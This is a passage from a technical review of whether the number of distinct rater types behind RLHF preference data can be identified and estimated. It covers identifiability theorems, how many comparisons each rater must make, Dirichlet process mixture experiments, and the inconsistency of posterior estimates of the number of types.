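If every rater makes a single comparison, the data contain only pooled choice rates. The only evidence of multiple types is then a mismatch between these rates and any single Bradley–Terry model, and this mismatch can be tiny. In the earlier example with rewards (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 4), a developer would need about 150,000 comparisons of each of the three pairs to detect it at two standard errors.

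The test also needs three responses to the same prompt, each compared with the other two. If every prompt has only two responses, a flexible enough reward function can match every pooled rate exactly, just as a single gap of 0.31 matched the 60/40 population. Any remaining evidence of types then comes from restrictions on the reward function's form and disappears when the developer relaxes them.

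The posterior for K can still change when each rater answers only one question. Suppose two raters each answer the same question once, α = 1, and G₀ makes every choice probability equally likely. The prior probability of two types is 50%. If the raters choose differently, the probability of two types rises to 60%, because under G₀ two members of the same type disagree only a third of the time on average. But a single type that is indifferent between the answers would explain the disagreement just as well.

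### Why binary choices can hide types

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that the problem can persist with infinitely many raters. In their model, a rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features with weights β, and the population has some distribution f of weights. Each rater makes one binary choice. The proof uses the evenly split population with opposite rewards from earlier. If half the raters have weights β, the other half have −β, and z is the difference between two responses' features, the pooled probability of choosing the first is

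½σ(β · z) + ½σ(−β · z) = ½.

This holds for every pair and every β. The data look the same whether raters are split over length, split over humour or indifferent to everything.

Bajari, Fox and colleagues (2009), in *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified*, show which information is missing. Near zero, the logistic function is

σ(t) = ½ + t/4 − t³/48 + …,

with no even powers after the constant. Averaging over raters gives choice rates that depend on the mean of β · z, the mean of its cube and so on, but never on the mean of its square. Pooled binary choices therefore reveal the average preference but not the variance, which measures how much raters disagree. *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models* (2009) finds a similar limit: the data determine only the difference between the density of preferences at β and at −β.

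A choice among three responses removes the symmetry. If two responses have the same features and the third differs from them by z, a rater picks the third with probability e^t/(2 + e^t), where t = β · z. Bajari and colleagues prove that every derivative of this function at t = 0 is nonzero, so the choice rates determine every moment of f. As Chidambaram and colleagues restate the theorem, it has four conditions:

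- The moments of f are finite and do not grow too fast (the Carleman condition), so that together they determine f.
- The features of each response vary over an open region around zero.
- A rater's weights are independent of the features of the responses shown.
- Each choice is among at least three responses and follows the logit rule, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options.

Raters only have to name their favourite answer, not rank the others. Suppose half of them favour long answers and half favour short ones, with a reward gap of 2 either way. If they see two answers of one length and one of the other, 42.5% choose the odd one out, whether it is long or short. Indifferent raters would choose it a third of the time. A single reward for length could raise that share above a third when the odd one out is long or when it is short, but not in both cases.

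Chidambaram and colleagues tested this with simulated raters who had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites and equally common. Each rater made one choice. Offering three options instead of two raised accuracy from 52% and 55% to 58% for the two opposite personalities, but lowered it from 65% to 63% for the third. Models trained with the true labels and much more data reached 76% and 77% for the opposites, so a population can be identifiable in theory and still be hard to learn.

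### What the result implies for a few distinct types

The counterexample is a mixture of two types that can be arbitrarily far apart, so clear separation alone does not rule it out. It requires the two types to be exactly opposite and equally common.

With linear rewards and enough variation in the features, pooled choice rates determine the share of raters with weights β minus the share with −β, for every β. If the population has a few types, none of them indifferent and no two of them opposite, the positive differences add up to 100%. No other type can then be present, so one comparison per rater identifies the whole population. But if 60% have weights β and 40% have −β, the difference is 20 points, and a population with 20% at β and 80% indifferent would produce the same data.

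One way to exclude opposites is to assume that a particular weight has the same sign for everyone. The economists Ichimura and Thompson did this, according to Bajari and colleagues. For raters, the assumption might be that everyone prefers accurate answers to inaccurate ones.

For items that each have their own reward, with no features, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that two Bradley–Terry types are generically identifiable from pooled choices among at least five items. "Generically" means that the exact choice rates determine both types' rewards and shares, except for a set of populations with measure zero. Four items are too few because two types then have seven unknowns (three relative rewards each and one share) but only six pairs. Five items give ten pairs for nine unknowns.

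The theorem assumes exactly two types, so it cannot justify inferring the number of types. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*, many cases beyond two types remain open. With full rankings of ten items, by contrast, Plackett–Luce mixtures of up to 24 types are generically identifiable, although exceptions exist once there are six or more types.

The abstract of Chidambaram and colleagues' work extends the negative result to any finite amount of binary data per rater, but their proof covers only one comparison each. With two, the probability that a rater chooses the first response both times includes the term

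E[(β · z₁)(β · z₂)]/16,

which contains the variances and covariances missing from pooled rates. Higher-order terms supply the remaining even moments. Under the theorem's other conditions, two linked binary choices per rater are therefore enough to identify f, given infinitely many raters and exactly logistic choices.

### How many answers identify K types

Without the logistic assumption, the inference needs more answers per rater. Suppose raters answer the same question twice. In one population, 95% of raters choose the detailed answer with probability 0.8 and 5% choose it with probability 0.2. In another, half choose it with probability 0.90 and half with probability 0.64. Both populations produce the same distribution of answer pairs, so two answers per rater cannot distinguish a small minority that firmly disagrees from an even split between stronger and weaker preferences for the detailed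 answer. A third answer separates the two populations, because 3.3% of raters in the first choose the short answer all three times, compared with 2.4% in the second.

*An Operator Theoretic Approach to Nonparametric Mixture Models* (2016) proves the general rule for a mixture of K types. With 2K − 1 observations per rater, no other mixture of K or fewer types fits the data equally well, and 2K observations also rule out mixtures with more types. The extra observation matters when K is unknown. For example, one population might have two equally common types that choose the detailed answer 20% and 80% of the time. Another might have three types that choose it 10%, 50% and 90% of the time and make up 28%, 44% and 28% of raters. With three answers per rater, both populations produce the same distribution of answers. With four, 15% of raters split two–two in the first population and 19% in the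 second, and detecting this difference at two standard errors takes about 400 raters.

Asking each rater different questions reduces the number of comparisons needed. *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher, 2022) shows that (2K − 1)/(k − 1) observations are enough if every set of k types is linearly independent. *Consistent Estimation of Identifiable Nonparametric Mixture Models from Grouped Observations* (2020) notes that three observations suffice for any K if all the types are linearly independent. With five such types and randomly drawn questions, each rater would need to make three comparisons instead of nine. Linear independence fails if one type's choice probabilities are exactly halfway between those of two others on every question, so a moderate type can be harder to establish than an extreme one.

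### A small type among a thousand raters

These minimums assume unlimited raters. With a finite panel, the number of comparisons needed depends on how often the types disagree and how firmly.

Suppose 950 raters belong to one type and 50 to another. The types disagree on 20% of pairs, where a member of one type picks the first response with probability 0.8 and a member of the other with probability 0.2. On the other pairs, both types have the same choice probabilities. Assume for now that the model is given both reward functions and must infer the type of one rater, who belongs to the smaller type.

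On a contested pair, a choice typical of the small type multiplies the odds in its favour by four, and an untypical choice divides them by four. We can measure evidence in nats, the natural logarithm of the factor by which it changes the odds. The average evidence from a contested pair is

0.8 log 4 − 0.2 log 4 ≈ 0.83 nats.

Only one pair in five is contested, so an average comparison provides about 0.17 nats. The prior odds are 19 to 1 in favour of the large type, or log 19 = 2.94 nats, so offsetting the prior takes about 18 comparisons.

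After 18 comparisons, the average member of the small type has only even odds of being identified as belonging to it. To pass even odds, a rater must make at least three more choices that are typical of the small type than untypical ones on contested pairs. About 41% of the small type's members (21 of 50) do so within 18 comparisons, as do about three of the 950 other raters by chance. For 90% of the small type to pass even odds, each rater must make about 55 comparisons.

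Raters need to make fewer comparisons if the pairs are chosen well. Four comparisons of contested pairs provide as much evidence as 18 of random pairs. A developer can include a few pairs on which earlier raters disagreed, but this finds only divisions the developer already suspects.

The inference needs more comparisons if the small type does not yet have a cluster. With α = 1 and the other 999 raters in one cluster, the prior odds against opening a new one are 999 to 1. Offsetting these odds takes about 42 comparisons, even if the new cluster starts with the right reward function. Averaging over G₀ increases the number further.

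### More raters or more comparisons

Estimates of the number of types can benefit from both more raters and more comparisons per rater. If a second type exists, choices by the same rater are correlated. In this example, the correlation between two choices on contested pairs is about 0.10. If 1,000 raters make eight comparisons each and the analyst knows which pairs are contested, that correlation is about 3.2 standard errors above zero. The analyst can therefore detect a second type before being able to tell which raters belong to it. The same evidence requires 28,000 raters if each makes two comparisons, and the correlation can't be measured if each makes only one.

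*Convergence of de Finetti's mixing measure in latent structure models* (Wei and Nguyen, 2020) shows how the errors in the types' rewards and shares depend on the number of raters, n, and the number of comparisons per rater, m. The result assumes that the number of types is known and that each rater gives enough answers to identify them. Up to logarithmic factors, the error in the reward parameters shrinks as 1/√(nm). The error in the shares shrinks only as 1/√n, because more answers from the same raters clarify their types but don't enlarge the sample of the population.

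Each rater's assignment to a type depends mainly on that rater's own comparisons. More raters improve the estimates of what each type values, but once those values are known, extra raters provide no evidence about which type a particular rater belongs to.

The table shows four ways to allocate 20,000 comparisons among raters from the example population. The assignment column again assumes that the reward functions are known. The last column gives the standard error of the small type's share if every rater's type were known.

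| Comparisons per rater | Raters | Members of the small type | Small-type members assigned correctly | Standard error of the 5% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,000 | 200 | 3% | 0.3 points |
| 20 | 1,000 | 50 | 47% | 0.7 points |
| 50 | 400 | 20 | 88% | 1.1 points |
| 100 | 200 | 10 | 99% | 1.5 points |

The small type contributes 1,000 comparisons in every row. A developer who wants to train a reward function for each type can accept uncertain assignments if there are many raters. One who wants to personalise answers for the same raters needs the lower rows, which have more comparisons per rater. But a panel expected to include ten members of a type, as in the last row, could by chance include only five, and it might miss a rarer type entirely.

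An analyst could instead estimate each rater's weights separately, without inferring types. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that the number of varied comparisons per rater must then grow with the number of reward parameters. For the earlier reward head with 4,096 features, each rater would have to make thousands of comparisons. In practice they would need to make even more, because the calculation assumes that the rater's exact choice probability for each pair is known, while a single answer records only one choice.

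More raters are also of limited use if they resemble the existing ones. Ten thousand raters who differ only about length, for example, would teach the model little about humour. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, studies reward models in which users share learned features but weight them differently. Efficient learning requires users' weights to cover every direction in the features that could change which response is best. Kang models individual users instead of discrete types, but if raters fall into K types, they have only K distinct weight vectors, which can cover at most K directions.

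### Missing rater identities

The inference requires a record of which comparisons came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues prove that without information about annotators, no method can, in general, learn to rank responses by their average reward across types. They also show that no M-estimator, a class that includes most practical methods that fit a model by minimising a loss, can consistently estimate how much rewards vary between types.

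Linking comparisons in pairs is enough to make progress. Shirali and colleagues train a second model to predict both choices by the same person. Let J₁ be its predicted probability that a rater would choose response A over B on two separate occasions, and J₂ the probability that the rater would choose A once and then B. Their sum is the average probability of choosing A, so

J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²

is the variance of that probability across raters. Dividing by the squared slope of the logistic function at the average reward gap converts it into a variance of rewards. The conversion is approximate and works poorly for strong preferences. In the 60/40 population with reward gaps of 2, it gives a variance of 2.4, while the true value is 3.8.

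A Dirichlet process mixture needs the same links, since without them it can only cluster comparisons, not people. Errors in some of the links also matter. If a company issues new identifiers for each batch of work, one rater with 40 comparisons can appear as four raters with ten each, and the model may be unable to place most members of a small type. If several people share an account, their mixed choices can look like a type that none of them belongs to.

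### Raters who judge different prompts

Rater identifiers are not enough if raters have no prompts in common. If each rater judges a separate set of prompts and the reward function can take any value on any prompt, one reward function can fit all the choices, which then provide no evidence of types. That evidence must come from features that connect the prompts. For example, we can infer that two raters who judged different prompts disagree about length only if we assume that each rater gives length the same weight on every prompt.

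Chidambaram and colleagues assume that prompts are unrelated to type, and argue that this holds because developers assign prompts to annotators at random. The assumption fails when raters write their own prompts. If programmers ask about code and prefer short answers, while students ask about history and prefer long ones, the comparisons don't show whether length preferences differ between people or between subjects. The theorem on three-way choices also requires the responses to be unrelated to type, which rules out data from a system that has already adapted its answers to each user. Having every rater judge the same small set of prompts would address both problems.

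### What public datasets provide

Public preference data often don't meet these requirements. Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments records the chosen and rejected responses but has no rater identifiers, so nobody can tell which choices came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues relabelled it with three simulated types for their experiments.

PRISM identifies its users. If each of the average user's 5.7 conversations provided one comparison as informative as those in the example, an average member of the small type would supply about 0.95 nats of evidence. The odds would still favour the large type by about 7 to 1. Ratings of several responses in the same conversation add more pairs, but those pairs all concern one prompt and reveal little if the types agree about it.

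Simulated datasets can include more comparisons per rater. For one experiment, Chidambaram and colleagues used national opinion polls to simulate 1,500 training users and gave each 32 different questions. At 0.17 nats per comparison, 32 answers would shift the odds from 19 to 1 against the small type to about 11 to 1 in its favour.

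## Experiments on recovering types

Researchers can test a Dirichlet process mixture by generating data from a known number of types and checking how many it recovers. They have done so with demonstrations, pairwise choices and rankings. Tests on real people are harder to interpret because nobody knows the true number of types. No one appears to have run either kind of test on the raters of a language model's outputs.

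### Demonstrations from known reward functions

Choi and Kim tested their model on simulated agents that reveal their rewards through actions instead of choices between outputs. In the first test, agents with three different reward functions moved around a grid of 64 cells. Choi and Kim increased the number of 40-step trajectories per agent to as many as 12 and compared the Dirichlet process mixture with an EM mixture that allowed at most three, six or nine clusters. With little data, neither mixture recovered the rewards much better than a method that learned from each trajectory separately. With more data, both mixtures did much better than that method, and the Dirichlet process mixture beat the EM mixture at all three limits.

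The second test used a simulated highway and three drivers. Two liked to drive fast, one in the left lane and one in the right, and the third preferred to drive more slowly and collide with other cars. Each driver supplied three trajectories, and Choi and Kim repeated the test on ten sets of data. They tried both a uniform and a normal base distribution for the Dirichlet process mixture.

| Method | Average number of clusters | Datasets with exactly three clusters | Loss from acting on the learned reward |
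|---|---|---|---|
| EM, at most three clusters | 2.2 | 3 of 10 | 4.53 |
| EM, at most six clusters | 3.1 | 7 of 10 | 0.89 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform G₀ | 3.3 | 7 of 10 | 0.35 |
| Dirichlet process, normal G₀ | 3.1 | 9 of 10 | 0.36 |
| Each trajectory separately | – | – | 0.52 |

Choi and Kim report only averages and standard errors for the number of clusters. The third column follows from these if the count for each dataset was a single whole number.

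The EM mixture did worst when its cluster limit was the true number of drivers, because it got stuck in poor solutions and often merged two drivers into one cluster. With the limit raised to six, it could escape those solutions, and it found three clusters as often as the Dirichlet process mixture with a uniform G₀. So part of the Dirichlet process mixture's advantage comes from searching better, which a finite mixture could also do.

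The prior may also have helped. Choi and Kim don't state their value of α, but with α = 1 the prior mean is 2.8 clusters for nine trajectories, which is already close to the correct number.

Katupilla and Lakshminath ran a test in which the prior could not have helped find the right number of types. They generated 20 trajectories on a 100-cell grid of coloured objects, ten from an agent rewarded for being near red objects and ten from one rewarded for avoiding red objects and seeking blue ones. They set α = 5, which gave a prior mean of about 8.5 clusters and a prior probability of only 0.04% for exactly two. Their main run still ended with two clusters, and every trajectory was in the right one.

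The shorter runs with α from 1 to 10 were less successful. Katupilla and Lakshminath scored each grouping with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match with the true groups and about 0 for a random grouping.

| α | Clusters expected under the prior | Clusters found | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3 | 0.458 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 3 | 0.458 |
| 5 | 8.5 | 3 | 0.458 |
| 7 | 9.8 | 4 | 0.667 |
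| 10 | 11.3 | 4 | 0.547 |

The number of types found hardly changes while the prior expectation triples, but this is weak evidence that α doesn't matter. The first three runs have the same reward error to three decimal places. All the runs started from the same random seed, so these three probably followed the same path and are closer to one observation than to three.

In their test of computing speed, a run of 100 sweeps on one processor scored 0.800, while a run of 300 sweeps with what appear to be the same settings scored 0.458. This strengthens the earlier suspicion that chance affects the results, and they report no averages over seeds that would show how much. Their conclusion that α = 5 "robustly recovers" two types is based on one successful run, and the table also includes an unsuccessful run at the same α.

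In the speed test, the parallel version of the sampler also grouped the trajectories much less accurately with sixteen processors than with two. The adjusted Rand index fell from 0.905 to 0.035 because of the faulty merging step described earlier.

### Counts and memberships can disagree

A model can find the right number of types and still assign members to the wrong ones. Katupilla and Lakshminath added ten trajectories from a third agent, which sought black objects and avoided green ones. They report that the sampler found three clusters in every run, but the adjusted Rand index was only 0.58. For comparison, a grouping that recovered one type perfectly and split each of the other two evenly between the remaining two clusters would score 0.46.

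The poor score was partly due to the grid, which happened to contain no blue objects. The agent meant to seek blue could therefore only avoid red, and its path often resembled that of the agent seeking black. Values of α from 5 to 15 did not improve the score. Katupilla and Lakshminath then generated 20 other grids and found only one with red, blue and black objects. The score on that grid was 0.48.

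Their account of this last run contradicts the claim about all runs. They write that the chain had three clusters only between sweeps 150 and 250 and then repeatedly merged two of the types. The three-type experiment is therefore weak evidence that the sampler can recover even the number of types.

Reward modellers could easily run into the same problem that the missing blue objects caused. If two groups of raters disagree about humour but judge only answers to tax questions, their choices will look alike, whatever α is.

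Choi and Kim's third test had the opposite result, with mostly sensible groups but the wrong count. Four people with different styles each played the video game *Mario Bros* three times. The model found five clusters:

| Player | Clusters of the three games |
|---|---|
| Expert, who collects coins and kills enemies | 1, 1, 1 |
| Coin collector, who avoids killing | 1, 2, 2 |
| Enemy killer, who avoids coins | 3, 3, 4 |
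| Fast player, who avoids both | 5, 5, 5 |

Choi and Kim count one error, the coin collector's game in the expert's cluster. They don't count the split of the enemy killer's games into clusters 3 and 4, which produces the fifth cluster. Both clusters have a learned reward of 1.00 for killing an enemy, but the reward for collecting a coin is −1.00 in cluster 3 and −0.42 in cluster 4, because the player avoided coins less in one game. The model clusters games, not players, so it can put one player's games in different clusters.

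The EM mixture did worse. Choi and Kim restarted it 100 times with a limit of four clusters and again with a limit of eight, and it ended with three clusters in both cases.

### Known types behind choices and rankings

The experiments on the model of user communities described earlier used pairwise choices, which are closer to a reward model's training data. Abbasnejad, Sanner and colleagues introduced that model in 2013 in *Learning Community-Based Preferences via Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Gaussian Processes*, and Abbasnejad's thesis gives the details of the experiments. The simulation had 60 users in four communities and ten items, each of which appealed to exactly one community. The model was fitted to 60% of each user's choices. It found the four communities, put every user in the right one and predicted all the remaining choices correctly.

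This test is very easy because the simulated users made no random errors, so a model can treat any disagreement between two users as a real difference in preferences. With human raters, a model must distinguish real differences from random errors.

Zuccato, Vinciotti and Vitelli (2026) ran a harder test in *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data*. In a Mallows model, each cluster has a consensus ranking of all the items, and a member's own ranking becomes less probable the further it is from the consensus. They simulated 100 raters in groups of 50, 25 and 25, each with a ranking of 30 items. In one version, they gave the model about 30 randomly chosen comparisons per rater, out of a possible 435. In a second, they gave it roughly the top eight items from each rater's ranking.

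The Dirichlet process mixture found three clusters in 26 of 30 datasets with pairwise comparisons and in 28 of 30 with top-eight lists. The concentration parameter was 0.025, which made the prior probability of a single cluster 88%, so the extra clusters must have come from the raters' choices. These results are the best available evidence that the method can count types from a realistic number of comparisons per rater.

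Zuccato and colleagues also fitted finite mixtures with two to six clusters and looked for an "elbow", the number beyond which adding clusters stops improving the fit much. This method found the right number in only 10 of 30 datasets with comparisons and 17 of 30 with top-eight lists. The test was somewhat unfair to the finite mixtures, because many of the failures were plots with no clear elbow, where an automatic criterion such as BIC would at least have given an answer.

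In datasets where the Dirichlet process mixture found three clusters, it grouped raters as accurately as a finite mixture given the correct number of clusters in advance. With pairwise data, both had an adjusted Rand index of 0.79, and their assignments differed for only 3.5 raters in 100 on average.

Three features of the simulation made the task easier than it would be with a reward model's raters. Each rater's comparisons came from one fixed ranking, so no rater contradicted themselves. Two of the consensus rankings were exact opposites. Even the smallest types contained a quarter of the raters, so the results don't show whether the method would find a 5% minority.

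Zuccato and colleagues counted the clusters in a single summary grouping rather than using the posterior distribution of K, which they say often overestimates the number of clusters. An analyst who reads K directly from the sampler may therefore get a higher number.

### Real people with an unknown number of types

Abbasnejad and colleagues applied their model to two sets of real preferences. One was a public dataset on ten kinds of sushi. For the other, they recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked each to compare ten cars in all 45 possible pairs. Using the model, they found eight communities in the sushi data and seven in the car data.

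| Dataset | Communities found | Accuracy with communities | Accuracy without communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 4 | 100% | 95.17% |
| Sushi | 8 | 62.04% | 62.13% |
| Cars | 7 | 64.17% | 64.00% |

The model without communities gave each user a separate utility function and allowed correlations between similar users' functions. Equal accuracy therefore shows that members of a community can share one function without making predictions worse. Sharing also cut prediction time on the car data from 0.89 to 0.10 seconds. But the comparison cannot show that seven communities are better than one or three, because Abbasnejad and colleagues did not test a model with a single shared utility function. Accuracy was 64%, where guessing would give 50%, so other groupings might predict equally well.

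The estimate of seven communities also depends on choices whose effects the published results don't show. Abbasnejad tuned the concentration parameter by hand and took the number of communities from a single iteration of the short runs mentioned earlier.

Some of the seven car communities had distinct preferences. One preferred manual hybrid saloons with small engines, for example, and another preferred manual SUVs with large engines. But three preferred automatic, non-hybrid SUVs and differed only in engine size. The survey had only 60 people, an average of fewer than nine per community, so a few people's choices could decide whether these three are separate. Repeating the survey with new people would show which communities were real.

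Zuccato and colleagues analysed film ratings from 206 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They turned the ratings of 50 films into pairwise preferences and withheld one preference per user. The posterior probability of two clusters was about 98%. One cluster had 124 members with an average age of 32, and the other had 82 members with an average age of 26 and a smaller share of women. The model had no information about age or sex, so these differences suggest that the clusters reflect something real about the users.

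The 98% probability of two clusters depends heavily on the concentration parameter, which Zuccato and colleagues fixed at 0.007. The posterior for K contains one factor of this parameter per cluster. If the remaining 2% belongs to three clusters, raising the parameter to 1 would multiply the odds of three clusters against two by 143. Three clusters would then be nearly three times as probable as two. The third cluster might contain only one or two people, but the most probable K would still change from two to three.

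The Dirichlet process mixture and a finite mixture with two clusters both gave the withheld preferences an average probability of 0.68, so predictive performance can't settle the number of types here either. The elbow method was also inconclusive, since it suggested two, six or eight clusters.

The largest study covers all 53,757 people who applied to Irish degree programmes in 2000. Each applicant ranked up to ten of 533 programmes. *Bayesian Nonparametric Plackett-Luce Models for the Analysis of Preferences* (Caron, Teh and Murphy, 2014) fitted a Dirichlet process mixture of Plackett–Luce models and learned the concentration parameter from the data. The parameter's posterior ranged from 2 to 5, and the number of clusters was around 35.

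In the grouping they chose as a summary, 25 clusters had between 1,225 and 3,325 members each. A Dirichlet process favours much more uneven sizes, so the applicants' rankings were informative enough to outweigh the prior. Another cluster had 47 members with a wide mix of choices, and the rest had ten members or fewer. A developer who wanted to know how many substantial types there were would get a better answer from the 25 large clusters than from the posterior K of about 35.

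Caron and colleagues found the large clusters easy to interpret. Some consisted of applicants for medicine, law or construction, and others of people who applied to colleges in Cork, Galway or Limerick, regardless of subject. Medicine and law both require very high examination results, but no cluster combined them, which is evidence against a popular belief that students choose courses for prestige.

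However, the Cork cluster may be weak evidence of what its members value. Many Irish students live with their parents, so these applicants may have chosen Cork because they could not afford to move. Rankings alone don't show whether applicants prefer a city or lack the money to leave it.

Caron and colleagues derived all the clusters' preferences from a common parent distribution, which let different clusters share programmes. The most obvious choice of base distribution, drawing each cluster's set of programmes independently from a smooth distribution, would have prevented this. Any two applicants who listed the same programme would then have to be in the same cluster, and the model would collapse into a few huge groups.

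### Variation within a type

All these models except the Mallows mixture give the members of a cluster identical preferences. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Crowdsourcing*, Moreno, Artés-Rodríguez and colleagues (2015) measured how this assumption affects the number of clusters. They studied annotators who label items that have a correct answer, such as the species of a bird in a photograph. Their model groups annotators by how often they give each label for each correct answer, and it infers the correct answers at the same time.

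They fitted two versions. In the first, all members of a cluster have the same error rates. In the second, each annotator has their own error rates, drawn from a distribution shared by the cluster.

| Task | Annotators | Average labels per annotator | Clusters, identical members | Clusters, similar members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species of bird | 39 | 108 | 11.3 | 3.3 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 164 | 49 | 7.7 | 2.3 |
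| Order of two events | 76 | 61 | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Emotional tone of a headline | 38 | 26 | 3.5 | 2.3 |

On the first three tasks, the two versions recovered the correct answers equally well. On the fourth, the second version was one percentage point better. The first version needed up to three times as many clusters because it had to treat small differences between similar annotators as differences between types.

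These high counts came from the data rather than the prior. Moreno and colleagues gave the concentration parameter a prior with a mean of 0.1, which implies about 1.4 clusters for the 39 annotators of the bird photographs. The model found 11.3 clusters because each annotator had labelled all 108 photographs, enough to reveal even small differences in error rates. Collecting more comparisons per rater helps to identify types, but it can therefore also inflate K when the members of a type are not exactly alike.

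A reward model could follow the second version and give each type a distribution of reward functions instead of a single one. The analyst would then need to decide how much variation to allow within a type. Moreno and colleagues chose priors that made members of the same cluster more alike than members of different clusters, and a different choice could have given a different count. They say they are not trying to estimate a true number of clusters, which they consider poorly defined in real crowdsourcing.

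Their clusters also show how easily careless raters can form a type. On the bird photographs, 15% of annotators were accurate on both species and 36% on only one. The other two clusters, with 33% and 15% of annotators, tended to give every photograph the same label. Moreno and colleagues could call these people spammers because each photograph had a correct answer. Preference data has no correct answers, so people who always pick the first response might be mistaken for a group with unusual values.

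### Language-model preference data

No published study appears to have put a Dirichlet process prior over the raters in a reward model for a language model. Chawla and colleagues came closest in the work described earlier, but they clustered comparisons instead of raters, and most of their subjects were language models.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists the assumption that all annotators share one preference mechanism among the field's challenges. A Dirichlet process prior would address this problem. Kang lists several kinds of reward model that adapt to individual users, including low-rank, latent-variable and mixture models.

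The methods that sort people into groups still need a setting that determines how many groups they find. Shen and colleagues and *The Sign Estimator* require K as an input. In *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025), the learner does not know the number of clusters, but a threshold determines how similar two users must be to count as connected. Like α, this threshold affects the number of groups without fixing it.

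Two other methods don't require a developer to decide how many types of people there are, but they don't estimate that number either. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) describes each user by a hidden variable inferred from that user's choices. In a toy problem, it recovered all four reward functions, while standard training averaged them. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) learns a small set of reward functions that together account for people's disagreements, without using annotators' identities.

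*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) compares ways to cluster users who have each given little feedback. Estimating each user's preferences first and then clustering the estimates works poorly, because the individual estimates are unreliable. Learning the clusters and their rewards together gives more stable groups. A Dirichlet process mixture also learns them together, so this result suggests that it would be worth trying on the raters of a reward model.

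Suitable data are scarce, though. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Of the 13,383 users, only 115 had voted at least 25 times. These 115 wrote an average of 59 different prompts, which is about the number of comparisons the earlier example needed to identify most members of a small type. But a type with 5% of the population would have only about six members among them. The users also wrote their own prompts, so their preferences are again hard to separate from the subjects they asked about.

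The same study sorted the 115 users into three clusters by writing style rather than by votes, so the clusters need not correspond to three sets of preferences. It chose the number of clusters with silhouette analysis, which measures how well each user fits their own cluster compared with the nearest other one.

### The missing experiment

The first half of the experiment would use real prompts and responses but simulated raters, so that the true number of types is known. A developer could give 1,000 simulated raters linear reward heads from one, three or five types, with one type as small as 5% of the raters, and have each rater make 5, 20 or 50 comparisons. The developer should fit the mixture to each dataset with several random seeds and several values of α, some for which the prior expected number of types is below the true number and some for which it is above.

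The condition with a single type is especially important. None of the studies above reports how many types the model finds when there is only one. Moreno and colleagues simulated a population without distinct groups, but for it they reported only how accurately their models recovered the correct labels. The simulated raters in the single-type condition should differ slightly in their rewards and in how carefully they choose, as real people do. If the model infers four types among them, it is counting ordinary variation as separate types.

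The second half would need real raters who all judge the same pairs of responses. If 500 people judged 100 pairs, they would make 50,000 comparisons. The developer could split the pairs into two equal sets, fit the model to each separately and check whether people who share a type in one set also share one in the other. Groups that arose by chance should not reappear. The model should also predict unseen choices better than a single reward function does, a comparison that Abbasnejad and colleagues left out.

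A final control would shuffle the answers to each pair among the raters. Every response would keep its overall share of the votes, but one person's answers would no longer be related, so the data would contain no types of rater. If the model found five types in the real data and four in the shuffled data, the five would be poor evidence of different values.

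## Whether the inferred number approaches the true one

An analyst would want the inferred number of types to be consistent, meaning that as the number of raters grows without limit, with each making the same number of comparisons, the posterior probability of the true number should tend to 1. A Dirichlet process mixture with a fixed α does not have this property, even when every rater has the same reward function.

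### One type and a fixed α

The shortest proof uses measurements instead of choices. In *A Simple Example of Dirichlet Process Mixture Inconsistency*, Miller and Harrison (2013) take data from a single normal distribution with variance 1, so the right answer is one cluster. They fit a mixture of normals with variance 1, using a standard normal G₀ and α = 1.

Miller and Harrison compare the grouping that keeps all n observations together with the n groupings that separate one observation from the rest. As explained earlier, the combined prior odds of these n groupings do not shrink as n grows. Separating an observation also lowers the marginal likelihood by only a bounded factor on average, so the posterior probability of one cluster cannot settle above about 74%, however large the sample. Groupings that separate k observations add an amount proportional to 1/k to the odds against one cluster,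 and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. They conclude that the probability of one cluster tends to 0.

The same reasoning applies to raters who all choose the detailed answer 80% of the time. The evidence for giving one rater a separate cluster is the probability of that rater's choices averaged over G₀, divided by the probability of those choices under the shared reward. This ratio is below 1 for most raters and very high for a few unusual ones. Its expected value is 1, because multiplying the ratio for each possible pattern of choices by that pattern's probability under the shared reward gives its probability under G₀, and these probabilities add up to 1.

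The odds of one rater being in a separate cluster, against all raters sharing a single cluster, therefore tend to α. Separate groups of two add α/2 to the odds of two clusters against one, groups of three add α/3, and so on. With α = 1, groups of up to 30 raters are enough to make two clusters four times as probable as one in the limit. A real panel is some way from this limit. If 1,000 raters make 20 comparisons each, the rarest patterns usually don't occur, and the odds of one rater being in a separate cluster are only about 0.5α.

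### The general theorem

Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor Process Mixtures for the Number of Components*, extend the result to any true number of types and to the Pitman–Yor process. They prove that the posterior probability of the true number stays below 1 under two conditions:

- Moving one rater into a new cluster divides the prior probability of the grouping by at most a multiple of n.
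- However the raters are grouped, a fixed share of them can be moved in this way without dividing the marginal likelihood by more than some constant.

The proof again relies on counting moves. About n raters can each be moved into a new cluster, and each move multiplies the prior probability by about 1/n, so groupings with one extra cluster keep a total probability comparable to that of groupings with the correct number. Miller and Harrison argue that the main cause is the prior's preference for unequal cluster sizes, which makes tiny clusters relatively probable, rather than the growth in its expected number of clusters.

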